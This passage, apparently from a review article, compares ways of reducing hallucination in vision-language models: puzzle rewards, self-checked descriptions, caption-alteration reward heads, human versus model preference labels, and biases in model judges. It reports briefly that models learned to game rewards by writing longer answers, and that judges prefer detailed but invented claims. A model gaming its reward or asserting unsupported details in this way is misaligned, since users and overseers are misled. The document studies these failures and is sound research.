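| Inpainting: fill a hole in the picture | – | Pick the missing piece from four |
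| Correspondence: find numbered points in a distorted copy | – | Match six points |

In both methods the VLM reasons in text before it answers, and GRPO compares several attempts at the same puzzle. Guo and colleagues give a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues do the same for rotation, matching and inpainting, but give partial credit for jigsaws and correspondence, so placing three of nine tiles correctly earns a third of a point. They also add 0.2 for following the required format.

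Partial credit matters because nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved none of the nine-tile test puzzles before training. With all-or-nothing scoring, almost every group of attempts would have received only zeros, which give GRPO no training signal. The model also did poorly on easier puzzles, naming the correct rotation 18.6% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

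Guo and colleagues trained this model on each puzzle separately. They tested it on MMBench and SEED-Bench, two large sets of multiple-choice questions about images, and on CapArena, where GPT-4o compares the model's captions with those of other VLMs.

| Puzzle used in training | MMBench | SEED-Bench | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 60.8 | 48.3 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 69.1 | 55.3 |
| Position | 80.1 | 69.8 | 51.0 |
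| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 67.7 | 55.6 |
| Matching | 69.3 | 61.9 | 56.5 |

The matching puzzle lowered the MMBench score. It was too easy, since the model soon got nearly every answer right, and Guo and colleagues think it learned superficial cues. Distorting the crops more strongly raised the score to 77.9. But making a puzzle harder could also lower the score, which fell to 75.1 when the jigsaw had nine tiles instead of four. Training on all four puzzles together gave 78.8, lower than training on rotation or position alone. The matching puzzle was the worst for multiple-choice questions but produced the best captions, so a puzzle's effect on one task doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

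Better vision may explain only part of the MMBench gains. Guo and colleagues made the training puzzles from MMBench's own images, though without using its questions or answers. Rotation training raised accuracy on questions about social relations from 38.4% to 88.4%, the largest gain for any type of question. Measuring angles seems unlikely to teach a model about relations between people. The matching puzzle raised the same score to 81.4% even as it lowered the overall average. Training on the position puzzle slightly lowered accuracy on MMBench's questions about spatial relationships, from 45.2% to 42.4%, although it helped with similar questions on SEED-Bench. The small model may already have had much of the ability it needed, and practice in reasoning and then committing to an answer may have helped it use that ability.

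The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which started at 92.4% on social relations, gained at most 1.4 points on MMBench from the same four puzzles. Guo and colleagues conclude that the puzzles were too easy for it. Consistent with this, a harder matching puzzle that used lookalike photographs as the wrong choices raised its average on four other benchmarks from 57.6 to 62.6.

SSL-R1 is a cleaner test of whether puzzle skills carry over to other tasks. Xie and colleagues trained each model once, on 591,000 puzzles made from COCO photographs, and tested it on 13 benchmarks. The average score rose from 54.9 to 58.3 for the 3B model and from 58.9 to 62.8 for the 7B model, so the gain did not shrink with model size here. Each type of puzzle improved the 3B model's average when used alone, by 1.5 points for inpainting and up to 2.1 for correspondence. Combining the types helped more, although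 adding inpainting to the other four raised the average by less than 0.1 points.

The benefits were uneven. The 3B model gained 9.8 points on a test of judging depth in photographs but only 0.4 on SugarCrepe++, which is closer to checking captions because it tests sensitivity to changes in a caption's wording and meaning. Skills did not always transfer even between puzzles. Correspondence training raised accuracy on six-point correspondence from almost zero to 92.2% but left accuracy on nine-tile jigsaws at zero. Training on matching lowered the model's accuracy on the easier inpainting puzzles from 21.0% to 10.8%.

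### From solving puzzles to describing pictures

The best argument for puzzles is that the language prior does little to help solve them. Text about desks doesn't make "90" a more likely answer than "270", so the model can earn the reward consistently only by using its image vectors. If VLMs hallucinate because they neglect those vectors, practice using them should improve captions too. Attention maps from Guo and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since the trained model attends more to the object in question than the untrained one does.

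They also suggest that rotation works because it violates the model's expectation that people and objects are upright. This explanation is less convincing because the prompt includes the original picture next to the rotated copy, so the model can compare the two without having learned how objects are usually oriented.

A label that is correct by construction isn't always useful, because it may be impossible to work out from the image. If the position puzzle shows a patch of bare desk, several quadrants might fit equally well, but only one earns the reward. A few such cases do little harm.

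More seriously, no puzzle penalizes a false sentence. One of Guo and colleagues' own examples of improved captioning shows a tennis court behind a fence. The trained model mentions a scoreboard reading "1 0 0" and says this means one player has won all three sets, which those numbers can't show. Both groups' results support the claim that puzzles make VLMs better at answering visual questions, but neither group measured hallucination in captions, so whether puzzles also make VLMs invent fewer objects remains untested.

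### Testing whether a description is sufficient

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compute a reward that is closer to what users want. They ask whether a VLM's description of an image contains enough information to answer a question:

1. The VLM receives the image and a question. It describes everything in the image that matters for the question, reasons about it and gives an answer.
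2. The same VLM then receives the question and its own description, without the image, and answers again.
3. If the answer from the description is correct, the visual reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer given with the image earns a separate reward for being correct.

For a question $q$ with the correct answer $a^*$, the visual reward for a description $c$ is

$$r_{\text{visual}}(q,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_\theta(c,q) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

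where $f_\theta(c,q)$ is the VLM's answer from the text alone.

A description might list a laptop, a white cup and a mouse on a desk that has no mouse. It would earn nothing if the question were how many objects are on the desk, because it leads to the wrong answer, "three", but it would earn the full reward if the question were what color the cup is. The reward therefore measures whether a description is sufficient to answer one question, not whether everything in it is true. A "description" that merely stated the answer would also pass.

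The method is only partly self-rewarding because it needs a correct answer to every question. Li and colleagues took about 47,000 questions with known answers from 24 existing datasets. Of these, 39.5% were on general visual reasoning, 30.5% on mathematics and 30% on science. The method doesn't need people or a stronger model to label the descriptions. In their example, the second pass lengthened training only from 10.5 to 13 hours.

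To see what the visual reward adds, they also trained the same models on the same data, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of visual understanding, mathematics and hallucination.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 |
| Answer reward only | 47.1 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| Vision-SR1 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 49.5 |

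For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct answers. Vision-SR1 added less than two points for these models, but made more difference for MiMo-VL. Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably has little to do with vision. The untrained 3B model scored 27.1% on HallusionBench, a test with yes-or-no questions, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Vision-SR1's most striking gain was on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, where the 7B Qwen model scored 44.2 with Vision-SR1 and 31.1 with training on answers alone. For MiMo-VL, the difference on that test was only 2.3 points.

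In another ablation, Li and colleagues tested whether the visual reward stops models from answering without an adequate description. They gave each description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted the cases in which Gemini couldn't find the correct answer even though the VLM had. Over the seven benchmarks, the visual reward lowered the average share of such cases from 9.1% to 8.4% for the 3B model. For the 7B model, the average was 8.7% with or without it. (The averages printed in the paper for the 7B model, 9.8% and 10.1%, don't match the seven figures beside them.) Li and colleagues interpret these cases as guesses from the language prior, but the VLM still has the image when it answers, so it may have used visual details that it left out of the description.

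In the published formulas, the advantage computed from the visual reward applies to the words of the second answer, which the VLM writes without the image, and not to the words of the description. If the code works the same way, the reward mainly trains the model to reason from text, which could explain the weak result. The 7B model's text-only scores are consistent with this explanation. It scored 56.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 53.4 after training on answers alone.

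### A reward model trained on altered captions

A program can also create the comparison by changing a fact in a caption. In *Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu and colleagues used altered descriptions to train a VLM directly. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used altered captions to train a reward model.

They start from Qwen3-VL and leave all its weights frozen. The model reads the image, the prompt and an answer $y$, and at each layer it computes a vector $h_t$ for every token of the answer. Li and colleagues take the vectors from an intermediate layer, average them, and multiply the result by a learned vector $w$:

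$$s(y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y} h_t$$

This linear head is the only part they train. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL it has 2,048 parameters.

The training data are captions of web images, each paired with an altered copy of the caption. One caption describes "two brown horses beside a red fence", and in its copy the fence is blue. The two have the same length, style and author, and differ only in one fact about the picture. A program can build 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds without using a model.

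Let $s_i^+$ be the score of the $i$-th original caption in a batch of $B$ pairs, and $s_j^-$ the score of the $j$-th altered one. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,\,j}\log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(s_i^+ - s_j^-)}\Big)$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 8$. Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the usual reward-model loss, except that it compares each original with all eight altered captions in the batch. A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum when the two scores are equal and 0.31 when the original scores 10 points higher.

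Li and colleagues used human preference labels only to choose the layer. They picked the one that did best on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is marked. The best layer was never the last one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reading the vectors six layers before the last layer, rather than at it, raised accuracy on the benchmark's main categories from 57.5% to 63.3%.

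### How the altered captions determine the reward

With the VLM frozen, training can only decide which differences between vectors count in an answer's favor. Let $d = h^+ - h^-$ be the difference between the averaged vectors of an original and an altered caption. If training also includes a simple penalty on the size of $w$, the best possible $w$ satisfies

$$w^* \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\; d\big]$$

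So $w$ is an average of the differences that the alterations produce, with more weight on pairs that the head still tends to rank wrongly, and the choice of alterations therefore determines the reward. The optimizer Li and colleagues used doesn't solve exactly the problem that gives this formula, so the formula only approximates what their heads learn.

Two of their failed versions show how much this matters. In one, the worse caption was always a caption of another image. The model learned to separate such pairs with 99% accuracy, but it scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. It had learned whether a caption fits the picture's topic, which the desk caption does with or without the mouse. In the other version, a person had written the better caption and a VLM the worse one. The head trained on these pairs was right only 36.0% of the time, and the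 captions it picked from a VLM's output had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. It had evidently learned to recognize human writing, much as the reward models that Amirloo and colleagues tested had learned to recognize original text.

Changing a single word avoids differences in style and length within a pair, but 56 of the 64 comparisons in each batch are between captions of different images, which can differ in length. As a result, the heads still learned to use length when scoring answers. The 2B head tended to score shorter answers higher, and the 8B head longer ones. On the safety and bias part of Multimodal RewardBench, where length happens to predict the right answer, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%.

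The single-word changes also cover only colors, numbers, sizes and positions, so they never add an object. Some of the other training pairs do add objects, by attaching the end of another image's caption or using another image's caption in full, but neither kind closely resembles an otherwise accurate description with one invented mouse.

### Two heads with the same benchmark score

On VL-RewardBench, the head on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL picked the better answer 72.4% of the time, 6.6 points more than GPT-4o, which took far more work to build but is now an old model. The head was about level with GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. Most pairs in VL-RewardBench test for hallucination, and the head scored 81.0% on those. It scored 47.5% on the general questions, slightly worse than guessing. On MMRB2, the only benchmark where Li and colleagues tried simply asking the same Qwen3-VL model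 to judge, the model scored 64.6% and the head 59.9%. However, the head needs only one pass over each answer and doesn't have to write out a judgment.

Li and colleagues then trained two heads on different parts of the same set of altered captions. The first was trained on the alterations that most reduced CLIP's similarity between image and caption, and the second on those that did not reduce it. The heads scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3% and 59.7%. But on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the first head scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%, while on reasoning the first scored 56.8% and the second 63.4%. Someone choosing between the heads by their Multimodal RewardBench scores would not have expected either difference.

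The split is weaker evidence about vision than it seems, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption. These captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the altered word fell past that limit. The heads may therefore differ partly because one learned from changes near the beginning of a caption and the other from changes near the end. Either way, a difference in the training pairs changed what the head was good at, and nobody would notice that difference from the benchmark score.

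### Choosing among a model's own captions

Reward models are normally used to rank a VLM's answers. To test this use, Li and colleagues had two Qwen3-VL models write 16 captions for each image and used a head to pick one. With greedy decoding, 37.1% of the captions mentioned an absent object. When the 8B head trained on altered captions picked the caption, the rate was about 40%, which was no improvement. A perfect selector would have brought the rate below 8%, so most images had at least one caption that mentioned no absent object.

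The head could detect the kind of error it was trained on. When the candidates included a caption and a copy with one planted error, it nearly always ranked the original higher. It didn't favor originals over copies whose changes kept the caption true, so it wasn't just recognizing altered text. But one error changed the score only slightly compared with the normal spread among 16 captions, which differ in many ways at once.

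Li and colleagues then trained a head on 3,462 pairs in which a program had found one of a VLM's answers right and another wrong. About 1,000 were pairs of captions, which the program checked with CHAIR, and the rest were answers to mathematics and college-level questions. Choosing captions with this head cut CHAIR-S by 5.1 points, to about 32%. It also gained 4.1 points on a second set of caption prompts when they left that set out of the training data.

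On VL-RewardBench the new head scored 61.5%, down from 67.9% for the head it replaced, and its score on the hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. Its score on the reasoning part of MMRB2 barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%). The head that was best at selecting captions therefore scored lowest on the benchmark that seems most relevant to hallucination. This conflict may be avoidable. With the 4B model, a head trained first on altered captions and then on verified answers scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, slightly more than before, though Li and colleagues don't report how well that head chose captions.

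The caption result shows an improvement on CHAIR, which is a narrower finding than less hallucination overall. CHAIR provided both the training labels and the final score, so the head may have learned to favor captions that name fewer objects from COCO's list. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much the chosen captions left out.

Better selection also didn't clearly lead to better training. Li and colleagues trained the 2B model with DPO on pairs of its own answers. Pairs chosen by verified correctness lowered CHAIR-S from 44.6% to 41.4%, but pairs ranked at random lowered it to 41.2%. Pairs chosen by the head trained on altered captions did best, at 39.0%, but they also made the captions 7% shorter. Verified pairs did better than random pairs on CHAIR-I, lowering it from 8.3% to 7.3%, compared with 8.2% for random pairs. Since random labels contain no information about which caption is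 better, some of the improvement must come from DPO training itself.

### Should benchmarks decide which reward model to use?

Li and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on how well it picks the best of one's own VLM's answers. Their results on difficult questions about COCO images support this. The 8B head scored higher than the 2B head on VL-RewardBench, but it chose the correct answer from the 8B model's candidates less often (74.0% versus 77.6%). Both heads beat a majority vote among the candidates (66.8%), but so did picking the answer to which Qwen3-VL-2B assigns the highest probability (76.0%), which requires no training.

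However, among models that write out their judgments, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated very strongly (above 0.9) with how well they selected answers to MMMU-Pro's college-level questions. Both findings can be true if the benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones but can't rank judges whose scores are close or whose training pairs differ in kind. Li and colleagues' heads differ by only a few points and come from two families of VLMs, and each selection test used a single training run.

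It is therefore reasonable to use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist, then make the final choice by testing the candidates on the VLM's own answers. That test requires knowing which answers are correct. In mathematics, a program can compare them with a known solution. For captions, Li and colleagues used CHAIR, which relies on people's labels of the objects in COCO's photographs.

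## The case for keeping some human labels

Researchers who train VLMs without human feedback still rely on people to check whether the training worked. The CHAIR metric uses human labels, and people checked RLAIF-V's results. Defenders of human labels think people should also supply part of the training signal. They argue that people decide what counts as a good answer, and that people make different mistakes from a VLM, so people can catch errors that a model and its judge share.

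### What people contribute

Someone has to choose what a judge should reward. Sun and colleagues put honesty first and used helpfulness only to break ties. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators score each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, then rank the answers overall. The two rules can favor different answers, and no calculation on the image can show which rule is right. But making this choice takes little human labor, because a person can write the rule once and a model judge can apply it to thousands of answers.

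The argument that humans and models make different errors is stronger. One geometry question in MM-RLHF asks for the length of a side without giving enough information to work it out. Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both tried to answer it, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked Qwen2-VL's wrong answer highest. The human annotators noticed that the question couldn't be answered. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

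A little careful human work can also improve an automatic judge. When Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for RLAIF-V, they had people correct and extend written descriptions of 120 images, to an average of 706 words each. Text-only GPT-4 then graded answers against those descriptions. They didn't have GPT-4V grade answers from the images because it often misjudged which objects were there and how many. A human checker agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts on the new benchmark, compared with 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 gets only a few object labels and one human-written answer.

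### LLaVA-RLHF: human comparisons plus known facts

LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues released in 2023, was the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The model wrote alternative replies in 10,000 conversations about images, and people chose the better ones. Sun and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train the VLM on about 72,000 prompts.

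In early runs the VLM learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers, not more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues made three changes:

- The reward model also received human-written text about the image, such as COCO's five captions for each photograph, which gave it a reason to doubt an invented mouse even when its own image encoder missed the error.
- An answer lost reward if it chose the wrong option on a question with a known answer.
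- Longer answers also lost reward.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on the new human comparisons alone raised the LLaVABench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. The full method reached 94.1 and 2.1. The comparisons made answers more appealing to the GPT-4 grader, but hallucination decreased only after Sun and colleagues added the other signals, which drew partly on captions people wrote years earlier. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the two penalties, and a gain of 0.3 on a 96-question test is small.

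### RLHF-V: correcting the wrong words

In RLHF-V, also from 2023, Yu and colleagues asked why ranking whole answers teaches a model so slowly. They split the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is what people care about, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is any superficial habit that happens to go with it, such as a favorite word, and learning it leads to reward hacking. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, which doesn't mislead the model but makes it need more examples. If a person corrects only the wrong words in an answer, nearly all of the difference between the original and corrected answers is $Y_p$.

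Annotators corrected 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open VLM with a 13-billion-parameter language model. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. A measure like CHAIR, which checks only objects, would therefore miss most of what people fixed.

Training then gives extra weight to the corrected words. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. RLHF-V replaces that sum with

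$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $\gamma = 5$, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Suppose an annotator changes "computer mouse" to "dark coaster" in the 15-word desk caption. If each word is one token, the two corrected words carry 10/23 of the weight, or 43%, instead of 2/15, or 13%.

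On Object HalBench, the share of Muffin's answers with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On MHumanEval's 146 human-checked answers, the rate for all kinds of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that second drop came from an earlier step, fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short human answers, which alone brought the rate to 65.1%. The corrections produced the drop in hallucinated objects on MHumanEval, since the VQAv2 step left that rate at about 34% and the full method lowered it to 21.9%. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, as ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave an overall hallucination rate of 57.5%, a difference of three answers.

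The best evidence for a small human dataset comes from a comparison with LLaVA-RLHF's labels. Muffin hallucinated about as little after training on 200 human corrections as after training on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings. However, the corrections were made to Muffin's own answers, while the rankings compared LLaVA's answers. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on the corrections, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

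The RLHF-V paper also tested whether the corrections weakened the model's habit of naming objects that usually go with a scene. For the ten most frequent objects in each of four scenes, such as kitchens and streets, it compared hallucination rates across all images with rates within the scene. The rate rose from 3.9% across all images to 5.6% within the scene for RLHF-V (1.7 points), and from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5 (9.2 points). RLHF-V hallucinated these objects far less often, but a familiar scene raised both models' rates by about the same proportion.

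### MM-RLHF: human against model annotation

MM-RLHF used human labels on a much larger scale. More than 50 annotators worked for two months on answers to 30,000 prompts and produced over 120,000 ranked pairs. The answers came from strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all the answers to a prompt were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, which a judge that only ranks answers can't do. If all were equally good, they added an error to make a worse one. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues found hard multiple-choice questions on which a 7-billion-parameter model gave eight wrong answers out of eight, so there was no correct answer to prefer.

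Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the dataset lowered its average rate of unsafe behavior from 40.2% to 13.9%, but lowered its CHAIR-S only from 44.0% to 41.7%. Some of the safety gain may come from imitating the stronger models' careful answers.

To justify the expense, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with their annotators' rankings on 170 pairs. GPT-4o agreed on 74%. The result varied greatly with the type of question:

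| Type of question | GPT-4o's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Long answers about images | 95% |
| Video | 80% |
| Safety | 72% |
| Multiple choice | 69% |
| Short answers about images | 56% |

GPT-4o agreed most closely with people on the questions with long answers, which took people the longest to label, at more than eight minutes each on average. Each row covers only ten questions, but if the pattern holds, it suggests sending long descriptions to a model and short factual disputes to people. In the 74% figure, every disagreement also counts as GPT-4o's mistake, although human annotators disagreed with each other about as often in the VLFeedback check.

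The annotators' written reasons improved the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rankings alone agreed with people on 75% of the pairs. Agreement rose to 85% when the model also learned to write critiques from the annotators' short comments, which GPT-4o had expanded. The reward model beat GPT-4o on this data but not on VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, where GPT-4o scored 67.6% and the reward model did little better than guessing. Some of what it learned was therefore probably specific to MM-RLHF's prompts and annotators.

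Zhang and colleagues also report that training on human-ranked pairs worked far better than training a model on its own answers ranked by reward models. However, the human-ranked answers came from other, mostly stronger models, so the two methods differed in the source of the answers as well as the source of the rankings.

### When model labels beat human corrections

RLAIF-V's developers ran a comparison that came out the other way. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B three times, using the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset each time:

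| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answers with a hallucinated object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | Another model's original | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Corrected by people | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |

In the last row, LLaVA-NeXT-34B chose between answers that LLaVA-1.5 had sampled under the same conditions. Training on these model-labeled pairs left far fewer hallucinations than training on the human corrections. But using the human-corrected text as the preferred answer removed 15.6 points of the 18.4-point advantage, even though Yu and colleagues considered that text more accurate. Much of the advantage therefore came from how the answers were sampled, not from LLaVA-NeXT judging better than a person. The exact share is uncertain because the middle row changes the judge and the author of the preferred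 answer as well as the sampling.

The human dataset was also a poor match for LLaVA-1.5. None of the dataset's answers came from that model, and about two-thirds came from Muffin and the original LLaVA. Those two models' scores correlate negatively with LLaVA-1.5's across the question types in MMHal-Bench, so people had often corrected mistakes that LLaVA-1.5 was less likely to make. The experiment is good evidence against reusing old corrections on a new model, but it doesn't show what would happen if people labeled the new model's own answers. Adding the human corrections to RLAIF-V's pairs reduced hallucination further, which supports using both.

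Amirloo and colleagues come closer to equal conditions in one respect, because they trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The MMHal-Bench scores below come from a version of the benchmark in which GPT-4o is given the image.

| Training pairs | MMHal-Bench | LLaVABench | COCO objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
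| VLFeedback (GPT-4V ratings) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID (errors added by GPT-4V) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |

Human corrections gave the best hallucination score and the worst results on the other two measures. Sun and colleagues had warned that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench, so a model that mentions fewer of the objects in a picture may have gained some of its score from such answers. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the table compares whole datasets rather than just human and model judgment.

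### Cost, disagreement and coverage

Critics of human labeling first object to the time and money it takes. MM-RLHF has 9,575 image questions with long answers, and annotating them all once would take almost 1,280 hours at eight minutes each, whereas RLAIF-V's pipeline produced the data for all four rounds of LLaVA-1.5's training in 48 hours on eight GPUs. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) adds that preferences about images cost more to collect than preferences about text, because annotators must check how the image and text fit together. It proposes combining several kinds of reward to depend less on one expensive reward model. Labeling also has to be repeated for each new model, and human teams can't cover every type of mistake.

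Human labels contain errors too. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 model answers marked wrong on POPE and found the official answer incorrect or disputable in as many as 20 cases. Correcting spans reduces disagreement between annotators. But like imitating a stronger model, it can teach a VLM to guess at details its encoder can't capture, such as the time on a clock. Sun and colleagues raise this problem for human-written training answers in general.

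These objections are strong against labeling everything by hand, but weaker against collecting a few hundred corrections of the current model's answers or having a person check a sample of the model's labels.

### What a fair test would hold constant

To compare human and model judgment directly, researchers would have one VLM write several answers to each prompt in a fixed set. People and a model judge would then label the same answers under the same written instructions. Testing human rewrites would require a separate run, because rewriting adds new text as well as a judgment.

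A comparison of human and model labels would also have to use the same training method for both. In *DAMA*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLAIF-V's released pairs with a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training. Without any new labels, they cut the share of answers with hallucinated objects by 90.0%, compared with 80.7% in the original RLAIF-V work. If the human-label and model-label runs used different losses, a difference of that size between them would be weak evidence about the labels.

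The labels should be compared twice, once with equal numbers of pairs and once with equal spending. The first comparison would measure which labels are better. In the second, people would label far fewer pairs, so it would show whether their accuracy makes up for the smaller number. In both cases, people who hadn't labeled the training data should check the final answers for all kinds of hallucination and for omissions. None of the comparisons above meets these conditions.

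## Do model judges look at the image?

Self-judgment and outside judges both assume that the verdict would change if the image changed. A judge that preferred the same caption whatever the image showed would pass on its language prior and stylistic preferences, but nothing about the image. Researchers disagree about how much current judges rely on the image. One group found that judges choose almost as well with the image removed. Another argues that most judges do use the image and that the usual tests understate how much they do.

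### What judges lose without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had VLMs pick the better of two answers to a question about an image, with the human choice counting as correct. They used two benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge covers 14 kinds of image task, and VL-RewardBench collects pairs that even strong models find hard, most of them about hallucination. Their image reliance score is the accuracy a judge gains from having the image:

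$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

| Judge | IRS on MLLM-as-a-Judge | Accuracy without → with image | IRS on VL-RewardBench | Accuracy without → with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 65.5% → 66.5% | 3.20 | 57.9% → 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 64.9% → 66.9% | 2.54 | 53.7% → 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 2.82 | 62.5% → 65.3% | 4.02 | 55.4% → 59.5% |
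| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 60.0% → 59.0% | 2.52 | 46.3% → 48.8% |

These gains are tiny, possibly because the judges ignore the image or because the text alone usually shows which answer people preferred. The second is clearly part of the explanation. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs, so always choosing that answer would score about 68%, higher than any judge in the table scored with the image. A judge could therefore examine every image carefully and still gain very little accuracy on such a benchmark.

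A difference between two accuracies also hides changes that offset each other. If the image corrected 20 of a judge's choices and made 19 others wrong, the number of correct choices would rise by only one.

### Informativeness bias

To find out what the judges were relying on, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one with more explanation, context and detail. GPT-4o did this without the image and ignored correctness. They then compared a judge's accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the other one:

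$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative is better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative is better}}$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the first kind of pair correctly and 26.3% of the second, a gap of 59.0 points. The gap was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, the question is about a park's name, which the photograph doesn't show. The judge chose an answer with an invented name, although the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined.

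More informative answers tend to be longer, but a preference for length explains only part of the gap. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the gap shrank only to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini. A specific claim can be as short as an honest refusal to make one. Asked about the laptop on the desk, one model might reply "The laptop is a Dell XPS" and another "The photo shows no brand name". Both replies have six words, but the first looks more helpful to anyone who doesn't check the photograph.

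An informativeness bias of zero may be too strict a standard. Judging instructions commonly ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so a judge that is unsure what the image shows will reasonably give some weight to detail. It will then make more mistakes when the more detailed answer is the worse one. The human annotators have no gap only because their choices define the right answer, and a second group of people might well show one. Still, 26.3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so in these pairs detail usually outweighed whatever information GPT-4o took from the image.

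The same experiments contain evidence that the judges did use the image. Removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points, and the image helped most on pairs where the less informative answer was right.

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, BIRCH, that makes the judge check the details before it compares the answers:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image, removing or replacing claims that the image doesn't support.
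2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference answer.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference.

For the laptop, the reference would state that no brand is visible, and the reply naming a Dell would conflict with it. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 75.8%. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, and on the others from 85.3% to 90.1%. In a simpler version, the judge wrote its own answer and used that as the reference. This lowered overall accuracy to 65.1%, because the judge rejected correct details that its answer had left out.

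Gains across eight models and both benchmarks ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. They were smallest for models with weak vision, which can't correct errors they don't detect, and for one model that already had little of the bias. The extra step roughly doubles the time per judgment. Even with it, GPT-4o did slightly worse than chance on the misleading pairs.

### Blank images and wrong images

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models as judges on 1,804 samples drawn from 29 existing benchmarks. The judge gives an answer a score $y$ from 1 to 10. A program then alters the input in one of nine ways, each meant to expose a different bias, and the judge gives a new score $\hat y$.

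Five alterations should lower the score. The program blanks the image, deletes the question, does both, or swaps either one for an unrelated one. The other four should leave the score alone: adding a caption to the question, attaching an irrelevant image to a text-only task, making harmless changes to the picture, and printing words from the question on it. For the first five, the measure is the deviation, the average share of the possible drop that actually occurs:

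$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\; y>1\right]$$

A higher deviation is better. A judge has a deviation of 1 if all its scores fall to 1, and 0 if none fall.

| Judge | Blank image | Unrelated image | No image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
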